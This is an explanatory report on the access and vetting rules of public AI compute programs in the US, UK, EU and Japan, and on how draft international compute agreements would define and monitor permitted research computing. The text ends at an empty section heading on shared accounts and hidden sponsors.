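# Access and Vetting Rules of Public AI Compute Programs, and Their Possible Use in an International Compute Agreement

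## What public AI compute programs and a permitted-use tier are

Public AI compute programs are government-backed schemes that grant researchers or companies time on AI hardware. Applicants include universities, public institutes and small firms. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan each have a program. The hardware is usually a supercomputer with thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit the arithmetic of machine learning, on a network fast enough for them to work on a single problem. The programs are relevant to proposals for international limits on AI because a treaty that restricted the training of AI models would still need to leave a lawful way to do ordinary research, and these programs already decide who gets machine time, for what purpose and how much.

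### Why states lend computing

Governments give a shortage of computing as the main reason for these programs. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes an "acute under-provision" of public computing for AI research and development. Writing about the United States, Bruch (2026) says in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that an ambitious research question can need more computing than one laboratory or institution has.

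These programs also serve industrial policy. Japan wants to depend less on foreign AI and to have models that handle Japanese language and culture better, according to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026). The European program exists partly to help European companies develop large AI models. A government that bought chips to have its own large models has a reason to resist a treaty that limits training them.

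The programs supply only part of the computing that researchers use. In a survey that the consultancy Technopolis carried out for the UK government, national facilities accounted for just under a third of academic usage, and almost half of all users worked on local or private clusters (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). The national facilities' true share is probably lower, because Technopolis invited responses in a way that favoured people who already used them. A treaty that provided for research only in the public programs would leave out a good deal of research.

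### Allocations and GPU-hours

A successful applicant receives an allocation, which is an amount of computing time for one project over a fixed period. Allocations often come without money. In its entry-level scheme, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the British national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no cash. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, so 10,000 GPU-hours would keep four or five chips running day and night for the three months, or a thousand chips for ten hours.

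Not all the programs use this unit. The European program reports its awards in node-hours, where a node is one server, often with several GPUs. Japan's program charges in points. ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) gives a standard rate of 270 points a day for a reserved server with eight GPUs, or about 1.4 points per GPU-hour.

The amount of computation in a GPU-hour also varies with the chip, even within one program. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) gives hardware figures for a Japanese program. Each GPU in its 2018 machine could perform at most about 126 trillion low-precision operations per second, while each GPU in the current machine can perform about 1,015 trillion, eight times as many. A treaty limit in GPU-hours would therefore allow more computation with every new generation of chips unless the parties kept revising it.

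### The four programs

In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with computing, data, models and software provided by federal agencies, universities and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, leads the program. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). NSF is now making it permanent. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would lead a NAIRR Operations Center, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, under a five-year, $35 million NSF award. The center will coordinate the providers, run a single national portal, support users and move functions of the pilot into the permanent program.

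The award pays for an organization and its services. The contributors still supply the chips, so the NAIRR has no fixed stock of hardware to compare with the other programs' machines. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners and over 800 research projects since the launch. Bruch puts the number of research teams and educators at about 900, across all 50 states.

**United Kingdom.** The government pays for the machines in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), and two universities operate them. The largest is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. The University of Cambridge contributed Dawn, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, and has now added Zenith, whose servers each hold eight AMD MI355X GPUs. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists Zenith and Isambard-AI in the current line-up. Zenith entered early-access service in August 2026, according to the University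 of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's supercomputers, lists a Cambridge system with the same processors, almost certainly Zenith, at 156,672 cores. That figure fits 72 servers, or 576 GPUs, if each GPU's 256 compute units count as cores.

Access to the AIRR is free, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026), and the government has promised to expand its capacity twentyfold by 2030. Salmon summarizes a government-commissioned evaluation of the first phase by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities ran 414 projects. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but the evaluators already saw signs that the system's size was limiting demand.

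**European Union.** The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) is a Luxembourg-based EU body. The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members sit on its board. It shares the cost of each machine with the countries concerned, and pays half the running costs of the largest systems and 35 percent of those of mid-range ones. Shortly before its largest machine, JUPITER, went into production in Germany, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* counted 30,324 GPUs in operation and another 27,104 to come in JUPITER, Daedalus in Greece and Arrhenius in Sweden. JUPITER now ranks fifth in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Arrhenius opened in September 2026, and Daedalus was inaugurated in October (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Arrhenius has 1,528 of the new GPUs, according to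 EuroHPC JU, which leaves about 25,600 for JUPITER and Daedalus. Among the older machines, Leonardo in Italy has 13,824 GPUs.

The AI Factories serve AI developers within this network. Each is a hub that one or more countries build around a supercomputer, offering companies machine time, data, training courses and technical help. EuroHPC JU has selected 19 sites, and 13 "Antennas" that give other countries remote access to them. Several Factories have been offering time on existing machines while they wait for new ones. The Finnish Factory, for example, has offered time on LUMI, a general scientific supercomputer. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that LUMI's purpose-built successor, LUMI-AI, was still on order in August 2026, and that EuroHPC and six countries are sharing the €388 million price. A French machine, Alice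 Recoque, should follow in 2027.

Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) has offered computing time since August 2018. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) operates it. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry put an initial ¥36 billion (about $232 million) into the current version, ABCI 3.0, which reached full operation in January 2025 with 766 servers and 6,128 Nvidia H200 GPUs. About 3,000 people have used ABCI, and Japanese developers have trained language models on it, including PLaMo and Swallow.

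Takano and colleagues, who work at AIST and its affiliate, argue that ABCI has to change now that Japan's commercial cloud providers are growing. They want it to concentrate on startups and on national priorities such as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build and run for itself. They also planned looser limits on the size and length of jobs. Service for the current fiscal year began on April 30, 2026. ABCI (2026) announced that only existing users could apply at first, to continue their use, and that new applications would open later.

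### Training, running a model and simulating physics

Chip counts and GPU-hours measure how much hardware a project occupies. The usual measure of an AI training run is the amount of arithmetic in it, in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The same letters also appear in measures of speed, which causes confusion: a machine of one petaflops performs 10^15 operations per second, and one of one exaflops performs 10^18. The total for a training run comes from a short multiplication:

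total FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run actually achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 40 percent, a plausible figure for a well-tuned run, one GPU-hour on ABCI 3.0 yields about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

Training produces a model. Chips repeatedly pass examples from a large body of data through the model, measure its errors and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Running a finished model computes an answer without changing the parameters. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it handles. Training a small model with one billion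 parameters on 100 billion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or some 400 GPU-hours on ABCI 3.0. An exchange of 500 tokens with the finished model takes about 10^12 FLOP, so the training takes as much computing as about 600 million such exchanges. A popular model can handle more exchanges than that, so running it may take more computing in total than training it did.

Some projects train an existing model further, as the Swallow team did on ABCI to improve performance in Japanese. Counting only the FLOP used in that project would miss all the computation used to train the original model, perhaps years earlier and in another country.

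Physics simulation runs on the same machines as AI training but often needs more precise numbers. A climate or fusion model steps equations forward in time, and small rounding errors can build up, so such work often uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reports that AMD names climate modelling, advanced materials and aircraft design among the fields that still depend on this precision. AI training can use much less precise numbers, which chips process far faster. ABCI 3.0 has a peak of 415 petaflops at 64 bits and 6,220 at 16 bits, about fifteen times as many.

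Published rankings can therefore mislead readers about how much AI training a machine could do. TOP500 considers only 64-bit results, according to heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer*. In June 2025, ABCI 3.0 ranked fifteenth on that list but fourth on a benchmark that allows lower precision.

The two kinds of work also share buildings, operators and chips. EuroHPC JU lists both language-model training and whole-Earth climate simulation among JUPITER's uses, and the University of Cambridge presents Zenith as a single platform for its simulation and AI communities. An inspector who counted the chips in either machine would learn how large a training run it could support, but not whether one was under way.

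### Why a compute agreement would need a permitted class

A compute agreement is an international agreement that limits AI development by limiting or monitoring computing. Such agreements have only been proposed so far. Advocates focus on computing because it is the most tangible ingredient of AI. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centers, while algorithms and data are easy to copy and leave little trace. Broadly, the parties would declare their large clusters, accept some form of monitoring and promise not to train models above a stated size.

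Public supercomputers complicate that outline. They are large enough to draw scrutiny under almost any rule about clusters, but they also run much work that no government would want to stop, including some AI training. For example, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the British Antarctic Survey and the Arctic University of Norway used Zenith to retrain IceNet, which forecasts Arctic sea ice, and made it more accurate. A ban on all training would prohibit this work, but if all science were exempt, any state could label a run that the agreement forbids as science.

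An international compute agreement would need a permitted-use tier, which is the class of computing it would allow, freely or under stated conditions. The parties would have to define the class precisely enough that inspectors from rival states would agree on whether a given project belongs in it. They would also need a way to detect when a project that started inside the class has moved out of it.

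The public programs have some elements of both. Projects apply for access by stating their purpose, and they receive a limited allocation of computing with an end date. Software on the machine assigns chips to each job and deducts their use from the project's allocation. Few private clusters open to outsiders have this much paperwork on each user.

But governments wrote these rules to share out scarce computing time and to help their own research and industry. A reviewer can judge whether a project deserves its GPU-hours without asking how capable the resulting model will be, and a sea-ice forecast can use as many GPU-hours as a language model. The state that would vouch for the tier to its treaty partners also pays for the machines, and may want the models that the agreement restricts. The question is therefore whether the programs' rules could define permitted computing in terms that other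 states would accept, and whether the people who run the machines could detect and stop a project that went beyond it.

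## What draft AI agreements would require of permitted computing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed text for a compute agreement so far. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. Its aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until the world can do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and restricts some AI research.

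The draft agreement describes its numbers as guesses and concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international compute proposals in general are at a conceptual or early negotiating stage and depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet reliable enough. Even so, the draft is specific enough to show what requirements a research supercomputer would have to meet to stay lawful.

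### Three bands of training

Under Article IV, anyone could train a model with less than the draft's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities. For larger runs, up to the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to report the run in advance and wait for approval. Runs above that threshold would be illegal.

By the six-FLOP rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches the lower threshold after about 240 billion tokens of text, and one with 70 billion parameters reaches the upper threshold after about 2.4 trillion. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited training computation instead. They set the ban slightly below the computation used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about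 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Models trained with around 10^22 FLOP had so far seemed harmless to them.

For a training run in the middle band, the report would have to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing before training starts, and either could refuse or ask for changes. A British or Japanese program would need the consent of two foreign governments for every mid-sized run on its own machine. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, could request copies of the model during and after training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Researchers who train on medical records would also have to let the Technical Body's staff see the records under supervision, and the staff could reject the run if the researchers refused.

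Runs in this band could use only the methods on an AI Technique Whitelist, which the Technical Body would maintain. A university could train a mid-sized model with approved methods but could not use the run to test new ones.

Further training of existing models, such as the Swallow team's work on ABCI, has a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the parameters of many of them. The reasoning is that a treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop people from modifying them heavily.

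The draft sets these ceilings for each run but does not explain how to add up the computation from several runs on the same model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe one possible remedy, though they expected its hardware to need several years of research. A secure processor beside each chip would issue "receipts" for the chip's calculations. An inspector could then trace the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add up the calculations.

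The Technical Body could also grant carve-outs. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and allows others that the body's Director-General considers safe. A carve-out could create a presumption of approval in the middle band or let a supervised run exceed 10^24 FLOP. These exceptions are for activities, and Article IV has none for universities or national laboratories as such. An unauthorized run over the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the researchers intended.

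The Director-General could change a threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would last only thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China. If a threshold changed partway through a research project's year-long allocation, the project's next training run could become illegal.

### Every supercomputer on the register

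Article V applies to hardware regardless of its use. Each state would have to keep its covered chip clusters in facilities it has declared to the Technical Body. A covered cluster is a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, if the chips share a site, are connected by a fast network or work on tasks together. The unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

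The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of what it covers. ABCI 3.0's capacity is almost 400 times the limit. A single server with eight GPUs of the type in Cambridge's Zenith would count too, because at 288 GB each they have more memory than 16 H100s. A national facility for climate simulation would also have to register if its chips could train or run AI models, even if nobody there had ever used them for that.

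States would have 120 days to submit a register of their clusters and would then have to update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

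Owners could keep their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are, but clusters below about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of monitored buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is too much to ask, since many people already rent computing through the cloud. It would still be a large change for universities, because any local cluster above the 16-chip threshold might have to leave campus. Scher and colleagues' timetable for consolidation allows up to two years to find and register the smallest covered clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the draft agreement's article.

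Under Article V, states should also avoid keeping AI chips in the same facility as other computing hardware, because mixing them makes inspection harder. Many research centers house both. The commentary acknowledges that separation is not strictly necessary and might cause more trouble than it saves.

### Watching what the chips do

Under Article VII, states would accept continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. The Technical Body could use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and monitoring devices on the chips. Operators might have to declare each job, and the Technical Body could have some rerun to check the declarations. If it still could not rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

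This narrows the freedom that Article IV gives to small runs. A researcher on Isambard-AI would not have to report a run of 10^20 FLOP, but the machine would be permanently monitored, and inspectors would need some way to distinguish that run from one that required approval. The operator would have to keep records even of exempt projects.

The article would also let the Technical Body restrict how the chips operate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard limits on network speed as especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and very slow connections outside the group. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run.

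The method suits a company that only runs existing models. It would work poorly on a research supercomputer, because large physics simulations and training in the permitted bands also need chips to exchange data constantly. Limits on numerical precision, another option in Article VII, would interfere less with simulations that use 64-bit numbers, but they would hamper AI projects on the same machine.

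Research facilities might gain more from the article's fifth paragraph, which would let the Technical Body vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Scher and colleagues had in mind military and intelligence computers, as well as data centers that once trained frontier models, which would need closer attention. They add that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if states saw it as unfair. The paragraph could also support lighter oversight of a public research machine if the machine's operator gave inspectors a reason to worry less about it.

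### Research that size limits would miss

Article VIII would restrict some research however little computing it uses. It covers research on training methods that would greatly increase a general-purpose AI model's abilities or greatly reduce the computing it needs. It also covers research on ways to train outside monitored facilities and on improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. The Technical Body would sort restricted research into a controlled class, which states must monitor, and a prohibited class.

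The draft would keep application-specific research legal and encourages it. Its examples include climate modelling, drug discovery, materials science and medical diagnosis, so the IceNet team could keep forecasting sea ice. But a computer science group that found a way to train language models with a tenth of the computing might be breaking the law, even if its experiments used a small fraction of the 10^22 FLOP that anyone may use freely.

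States also could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or provide controlled chips for it. If a public program gave machine time to a prohibited project, the program's host state would breach the agreement, however small the allocation. Under Article IX, the United States and China could place auditors inside organizations whose projects are difficult to distinguish from restricted research, probably including university machine-learning departments.

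### Whether sixteen chips is too low a line

A limit of 16 chips would bring a great deal of ordinary science under international inspection. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing needed for harmful uses of small AI systems with the computing used in typical academic and business work. One biomedical experiment used as much computing as an attacker would need to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content. The study concludes that lowering compute thresholds far enough to block such attacks would significantly disrupt legitimate work.

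The line would also be hard to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examined how well outsiders could find data centers of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. At a site with 1,000, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. A state that hid a few containers might therefore escape the inspections faced by one that declared its university clusters honestly.

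Scher and colleagues recognize that enforcement at this size would be difficult. They chose the threshold mainly because of how long a training run would take on an undeclared cluster, since a higher threshold would let someone finish a prohibited run on hardware that nobody had to declare. At half of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would be prohibited. With 100 chips, the 10^24 FLOP run would take less than four months, and with 1,000 it would take twelve days.

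They also point out that few private individuals would exceed the limit, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They did not set it lower because smaller clusters are even harder to find, though they say the Technical Body might have to reduce it to eight. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, an equally strict limit would be about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. This trend is much of their case for restricting research as well as hardware.

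The timing argument is sound if 10^24 FLOP is the right limit for the ban. If the parties set the limit a thousand times higher, they could tolerate much larger undeclared clusters. The dispute matters mostly to universities and small companies, since ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI would be covered even if the cluster threshold were 1,000 chips.

### How other proposals treat research computing

Earlier and rival proposals set very different thresholds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would also ban systems above 10^24 FLOP, but it would start regulating them at 10^21. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 170 billion tokens would cross that lower threshold, and its developer would have to show that it followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. By 2025 Miotti and several co-authors had raised the ban to 10^27 FLOP in *A Narrow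 Path*, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed the same figure that year. Both of these later proposals, whose thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten compiled, also limit the speed of a cluster.

| Proposal | Oversight starts at (FLOP per model) | Ban starts at (FLOP per model) | Limits on cluster speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | None; states report "large concentrations" of chips |
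| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24; 10^23 for further training | Monitoring above 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Not set | 10^25, as an example | 10^20, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | License above 10^17, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | License above 10^18, ban above 10^20 |

The proposals with high limits on training can still set strict limits on machines. ABCI 3.0 has a peak speed of about 6 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so it would need a license under both *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan. JUPITER has more than 20,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and would exceed the speed at which *A Narrow Path* imposes a ban.

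The draft treaties also count operations differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, although developers train most large models with shorter numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not shrink the total by changing the number format.

These drafts do not amount to a policy on scientific computing. Miotti's treaty applies to both civilian and military development, and its operative articles have no exemption for research. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues has no such exemption either. Al Ramiah and colleagues would require large computing providers to check each major customer's identity, obtain documents about the intended AI project and log use under the customer's name. They had Amazon, Microsoft and Google in mind, but public programs already collect some of this information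 from applicants.

Under some proposals, an international institution would take over the most demanding work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which argues for a conditional safety treaty, reviews several of them. Bilge's plan would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would give a multinational consortium the sole right to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. Under either plan, researchers could develop models on a national supercomputer only up to the threshold at which the joint institution took over.

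Scher and Thiergart considered exempting some facilities from monitoring. Inspectors would locate all AI computing, exclude any facility that could not support a large training run, and monitor the rest. A facility might be excluded because it has the wrong kind of chips or too few of them. The weakness of this approach is distributed training, in which several sites train one model together. Data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a run too large for any one of them, and a state that wanted to cheat would have good reason to try this. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that cut the network capacity needed for distributed training by a factor of about a hundred. National AI supercomputers are too powerful to qualify for the exemption.

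For facilities that remain monitored, Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the operator records everything its chips have done, lets inspectors verify the record, and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Public programs already keep part of this record because they charge each job to a project. Outsiders would still need to verify it, and re-running a sample of the jobs would require a data center that both sides trust with the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

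### Six functions of a permitted tier

The drafts differ on numbers, but their provisions imply a common set of functions that rules must perform for any class of computing a treaty permits. A program's rule performs one of these functions only if a rival state could rely on it; satisfying the host government is not enough.

1. Identify the users. Article VIII is meant to cover a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and nobody could apply it without knowing who is logged in. The proposals are thin on this point. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only two would make computing providers check their customers.

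2. Know the purpose. The carve-outs in Article IV and the research rules in Article VIII both depend on what a project is for. The description has to be precise enough to separate a new application of AI from a new way of training general-purpose models.

3. Cap the size. The cap has to apply to the total computation behind a model. Otherwise a team could stay under it by splitting the work between projects or sites, or by starting from a model that someone else had trained.

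4. Observe the use. An application records what a team intended to do. Inspectors also need evidence of what the chips did, and the operator must be able to stop a job that has gone beyond its approval.

5. Report to outsiders. The register and the advance notice of training runs would go to an international body, and through it to the United States and China. A report that only the funding agency sees would not count.

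6. Bind the host state. Scher and Thiergart assume that the likeliest cheats are well-resourced governments, and a government that owns a supercomputer can overrule the people who run it. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore places duties on the state as well as the operator. For a violation, the Executive Council could make a state give up AI hardware. A state that left the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, disable its covered clusters or send them abroad, including those that had only ever done science.

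## Who may apply and how users are vetted

Public AI compute programs deal mainly with organizations, and most of their eligibility rules concern where an organization is located. Their checks on the people who will use the machine vary much more. Treaty inspectors would need checks on both organizations and individuals, because they would have to know who is logged in and who that person works for.

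### Which organizations qualify

The NAIRR is for researchers and educators at institutions in the United States. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, these include universities, nonprofits, government agencies at every level, and startups and small businesses with federal grants. The grant condition meant that another agency had already reviewed a startup's work. The more recent *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) says only that commercial entities "may be eligible". It requires the project leader and all other users to work through an eligible organization physically based in the country.

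Because the NAIRR relies on contributed hardware, each contributor can add its own conditions. Most of the machines are open to foreign citizens, but a few are not, and a project that meets the program's rules may still be ineligible for a particular machine. ACCESS, a separate NSF program for research computing, also allocates time on some of the same machines. An inspector at one of these sites would therefore find users whom two programs had admitted under different rules.

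Applicants from 44 countries and territories, including the UK, Israel, Türkiye, Ukraine and Tunisia, can apply for the EU's share of time on EuroHPC JU supercomputers acquired before 2020, according to its *FAQs*. AI companies have their own track, which can take up to 30 percent of EuroHPC JU's machine time and is free for small and medium-sized AI firms, including startups. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) requires users of this track to live or be located in an EU member state or a country associated with one of three EU funding programs. A separate science track, with up to 25 percent of the time, is open to universities, public bodies and companies that take part in EU-funded research. These conditions concern location, not ownership, so the German subsidiary of an American or Chinese company would meet them unless a particular call for applications set stricter ones.

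Eligibility in the UK depends on the access route. The *AI open access call* (2026) invited UK-based applicants from universities, industry and the public sector, but only research organizations could propose fundamental research. The Rapid Access route, which UKRI runs for quick, small awards, is open only to micro, small and medium-sized businesses that have a registration number from Companies House, the national company register.

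Company size matters in the UK because free machine time is a subsidy. In the open access call, machine time could make up at most 70 percent of a small company's eligible costs for industrial research, and 60 percent of a medium-sized company's. For experimental development, which is closer to the market, the limits were 45 and 35 percent. Companies therefore had to disclose their project costs and subsidy history, while universities did not have to give project costs. UKRI learns a good deal about a company's finances this way, but it collects the information to comply with subsidy law, not to find out who owns or controls the company.

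Japan's rules are in AIST Solutions' *共用高性能計算機ABCI利用約款* (2024), the agreement that ABCI customers accept. AIST Solutions sells ABCI's services on behalf of AIST. A customer, or "user entity", can be a company registered and located in Japan, or a Japanese university, public body or nonprofit. AIST can also approve other bodies whose main office is in Japan. For each research project, the entity forms a "user group" with a responsible user, who answers for the other members.

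ABCI's user group would suit a treaty register well because it links a set of named people to one employer, one stated purpose and one balance of computing points. Inspectors could use this information to find whom to ask about who was behind a job.

### From employer to login

Suppose a machine-learning startup wants computing time for a team of five, with its founder as project leader. One member is a doctoral student who arrived from abroad four months ago and is not on the startup's payroll. Another is a permanent employee who also holds a post at a foreign university.

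To use the UK's Rapid Access route, a founder must first show a contract with the company that lasts longer than the project. The open access call required only a "substantial relationship" with the organization, although the leader of an academic project had to be employed as a lecturer or at an equivalent level. These rules make it likely that someone whose job is at stake will still be at the organization if questions arise.

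Team members also need email addresses from their organizations. The NAIRR does not consider requests from personal addresses, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from a US national laboratory that takes part in the pilot. ABCI and ACCESS apply a similar rule to every user. ACCESS blocks all further requests from a project if even one user's address does not match the listed employer. A work address is easily checked evidence that an organization recognizes the person, but it does not prove that the person still works there or that nobody else reads the mail.

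Applicants must also name their team. NAIRR applicants list all members, including students, with their titles, affiliations and roles, and add citizenship if they want to use certain federal facilities. British applicants list everyone who will use the machine. ABCI's form is the most thorough. It covers every other organization a user belongs to and the country of any that is abroad, so an employee's post at a foreign organization should appear on it.

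ABCI also requires the responsible user to check the identity of every group member, using either a staff card with a photograph or an employer's document together with a copy of a passport, driving licence or similar card. The founder would then tick a box to confirm the checks. AIST Solutions receives copies of the documents only if it lets users apply individually. Usually, the company checks its own staff, which guards against an impostor who has fooled the company but not against a company that wants to deceive the operator.

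### Deemed exports and foreign influence

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Under a "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology within the country also counts as exporting it. For example, a visiting researcher could learn to use controlled software on a supercomputer in Japan and take that knowledge home without shipping anything. Japan's rule depends more on residence and foreign influence than on nationality.

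The startup's doctoral student would count as a non-resident, having been in Japan for only four months. The student would have counted as a resident immediately if the startup had hired them to work in its Japanese office. AIST Solutions also treats residents with a second affiliation abroad as non-residents, which would include the employee who lives and works in Japan but holds a post at a foreign university.

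Because of these two people, the startup would have to complete a checklist about every organization its five users belong to. It would have to state whether any of these organizations is in a country on two export-control lists, is on the government's list of foreign organizations of concern, has worked on weapons of mass destruction, or is a military body. It would also have to confirm that nobody will use ABCI for military purposes. AIST Solutions can then delay the project or refuse access. It also reviews non-resident users separately whenever a group renews its contract.

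A group made up entirely of residents of Japan does not have to complete the checklist, which includes a statement about military use, but a group with even one foreign student does. All users must obey the law and keep to their stated purpose.

Since fiscal year 2023, ABCI's users have also had to declare any strong foreign influence, even if they are Japanese citizens who have never lived abroad. ABCI's *"Deemed Export" Control* traces this to a change in export-control guidance in May 2022. AIST's *Concerning the Submission of a "Written Confirmation of Residency, etc."* (2023) explains the three categories of people concerned:

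- people who work under contract for a foreign company, university or government, or sit on the board of a foreign organization
- people who receive at least 25 percent of their annual income from a foreign government or a related body
- people who take instructions from a foreign government about what they do in Japan

Anyone in these categories goes through the same screening as a non-resident. AIST may need permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry before it provides the technology, according to AIST's *Export Control Form 8 (For ABCI users)*. ABCI sent all its users further requests about deemed exports in April 2024 and March 2025.

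This is the most direct check described here on the person behind the user, but it relies on self-declaration, and someone secretly working for a foreign government is the least likely to answer truthfully. The declaration may still reveal a tie that an honest researcher's employer had overlooked, and a false answer gives AIST Solutions grounds to end the contract if it is discovered.

### Tighter rules since 2025

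The United States has recently moved toward using lists of barred organizations. After the NSF issued a notice on research security in July 2025, ACCESS stopped accepting people without an institutional affiliation, such as retired or self-employed researchers. It also barred users associated with a country or organization on any of five US government lists. One list covers state sponsors of terrorism, and the other four cover organizations, many of them Chinese, that the government links to military or other security concerns.

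ACCESS terminates the accounts of users with barred associations. It was more lenient with projects led by unaffiliated researchers, which could keep their existing allocations but not extend or add to them. Project leaders are responsible for making sure that new users meet the rules, so a professor may have to recognize a name on a Pentagon list. The lists are public and fairly easy to apply, but checking them does not reveal a sponsor that works through an unlisted company.

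These changes did not create a general nationality test. ACCESS still allows foreign collaborators, including some outside the United States, if an American researcher has a substantive role in the project and is not simply "a proxy for a foreign researcher". In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues told applicants that the NAIRR still required citizenship for only a few machines.

British applicants answer questions under the heading of "trusted research and innovation", UKRI's program for protecting international collaboration from misuse. The program sets expectations for due diligence on partners in the UK and abroad. In the open access call, assessors did not score these answers. For Rapid Access, a staff member considers whether anyone has raised concerns about the compliance information. The staff member aims to finish the whole review within two weeks, which leaves little time to investigate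 a company with a complicated history.

All these security rules are designed to keep technology from foreign rivals, but a compute agreement would have to cover a country's own citizens too. A Japanese engineer at a Japanese company, with no foreign income, could pass every nationality and influence check and then start a prohibited training run. The rules could also hinder verification. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes foreign inspectors, and showing them controlled technology might count as an export, so host states would probably have to write an exemption for them.

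### Shared accounts, hidden sponsors and new owners

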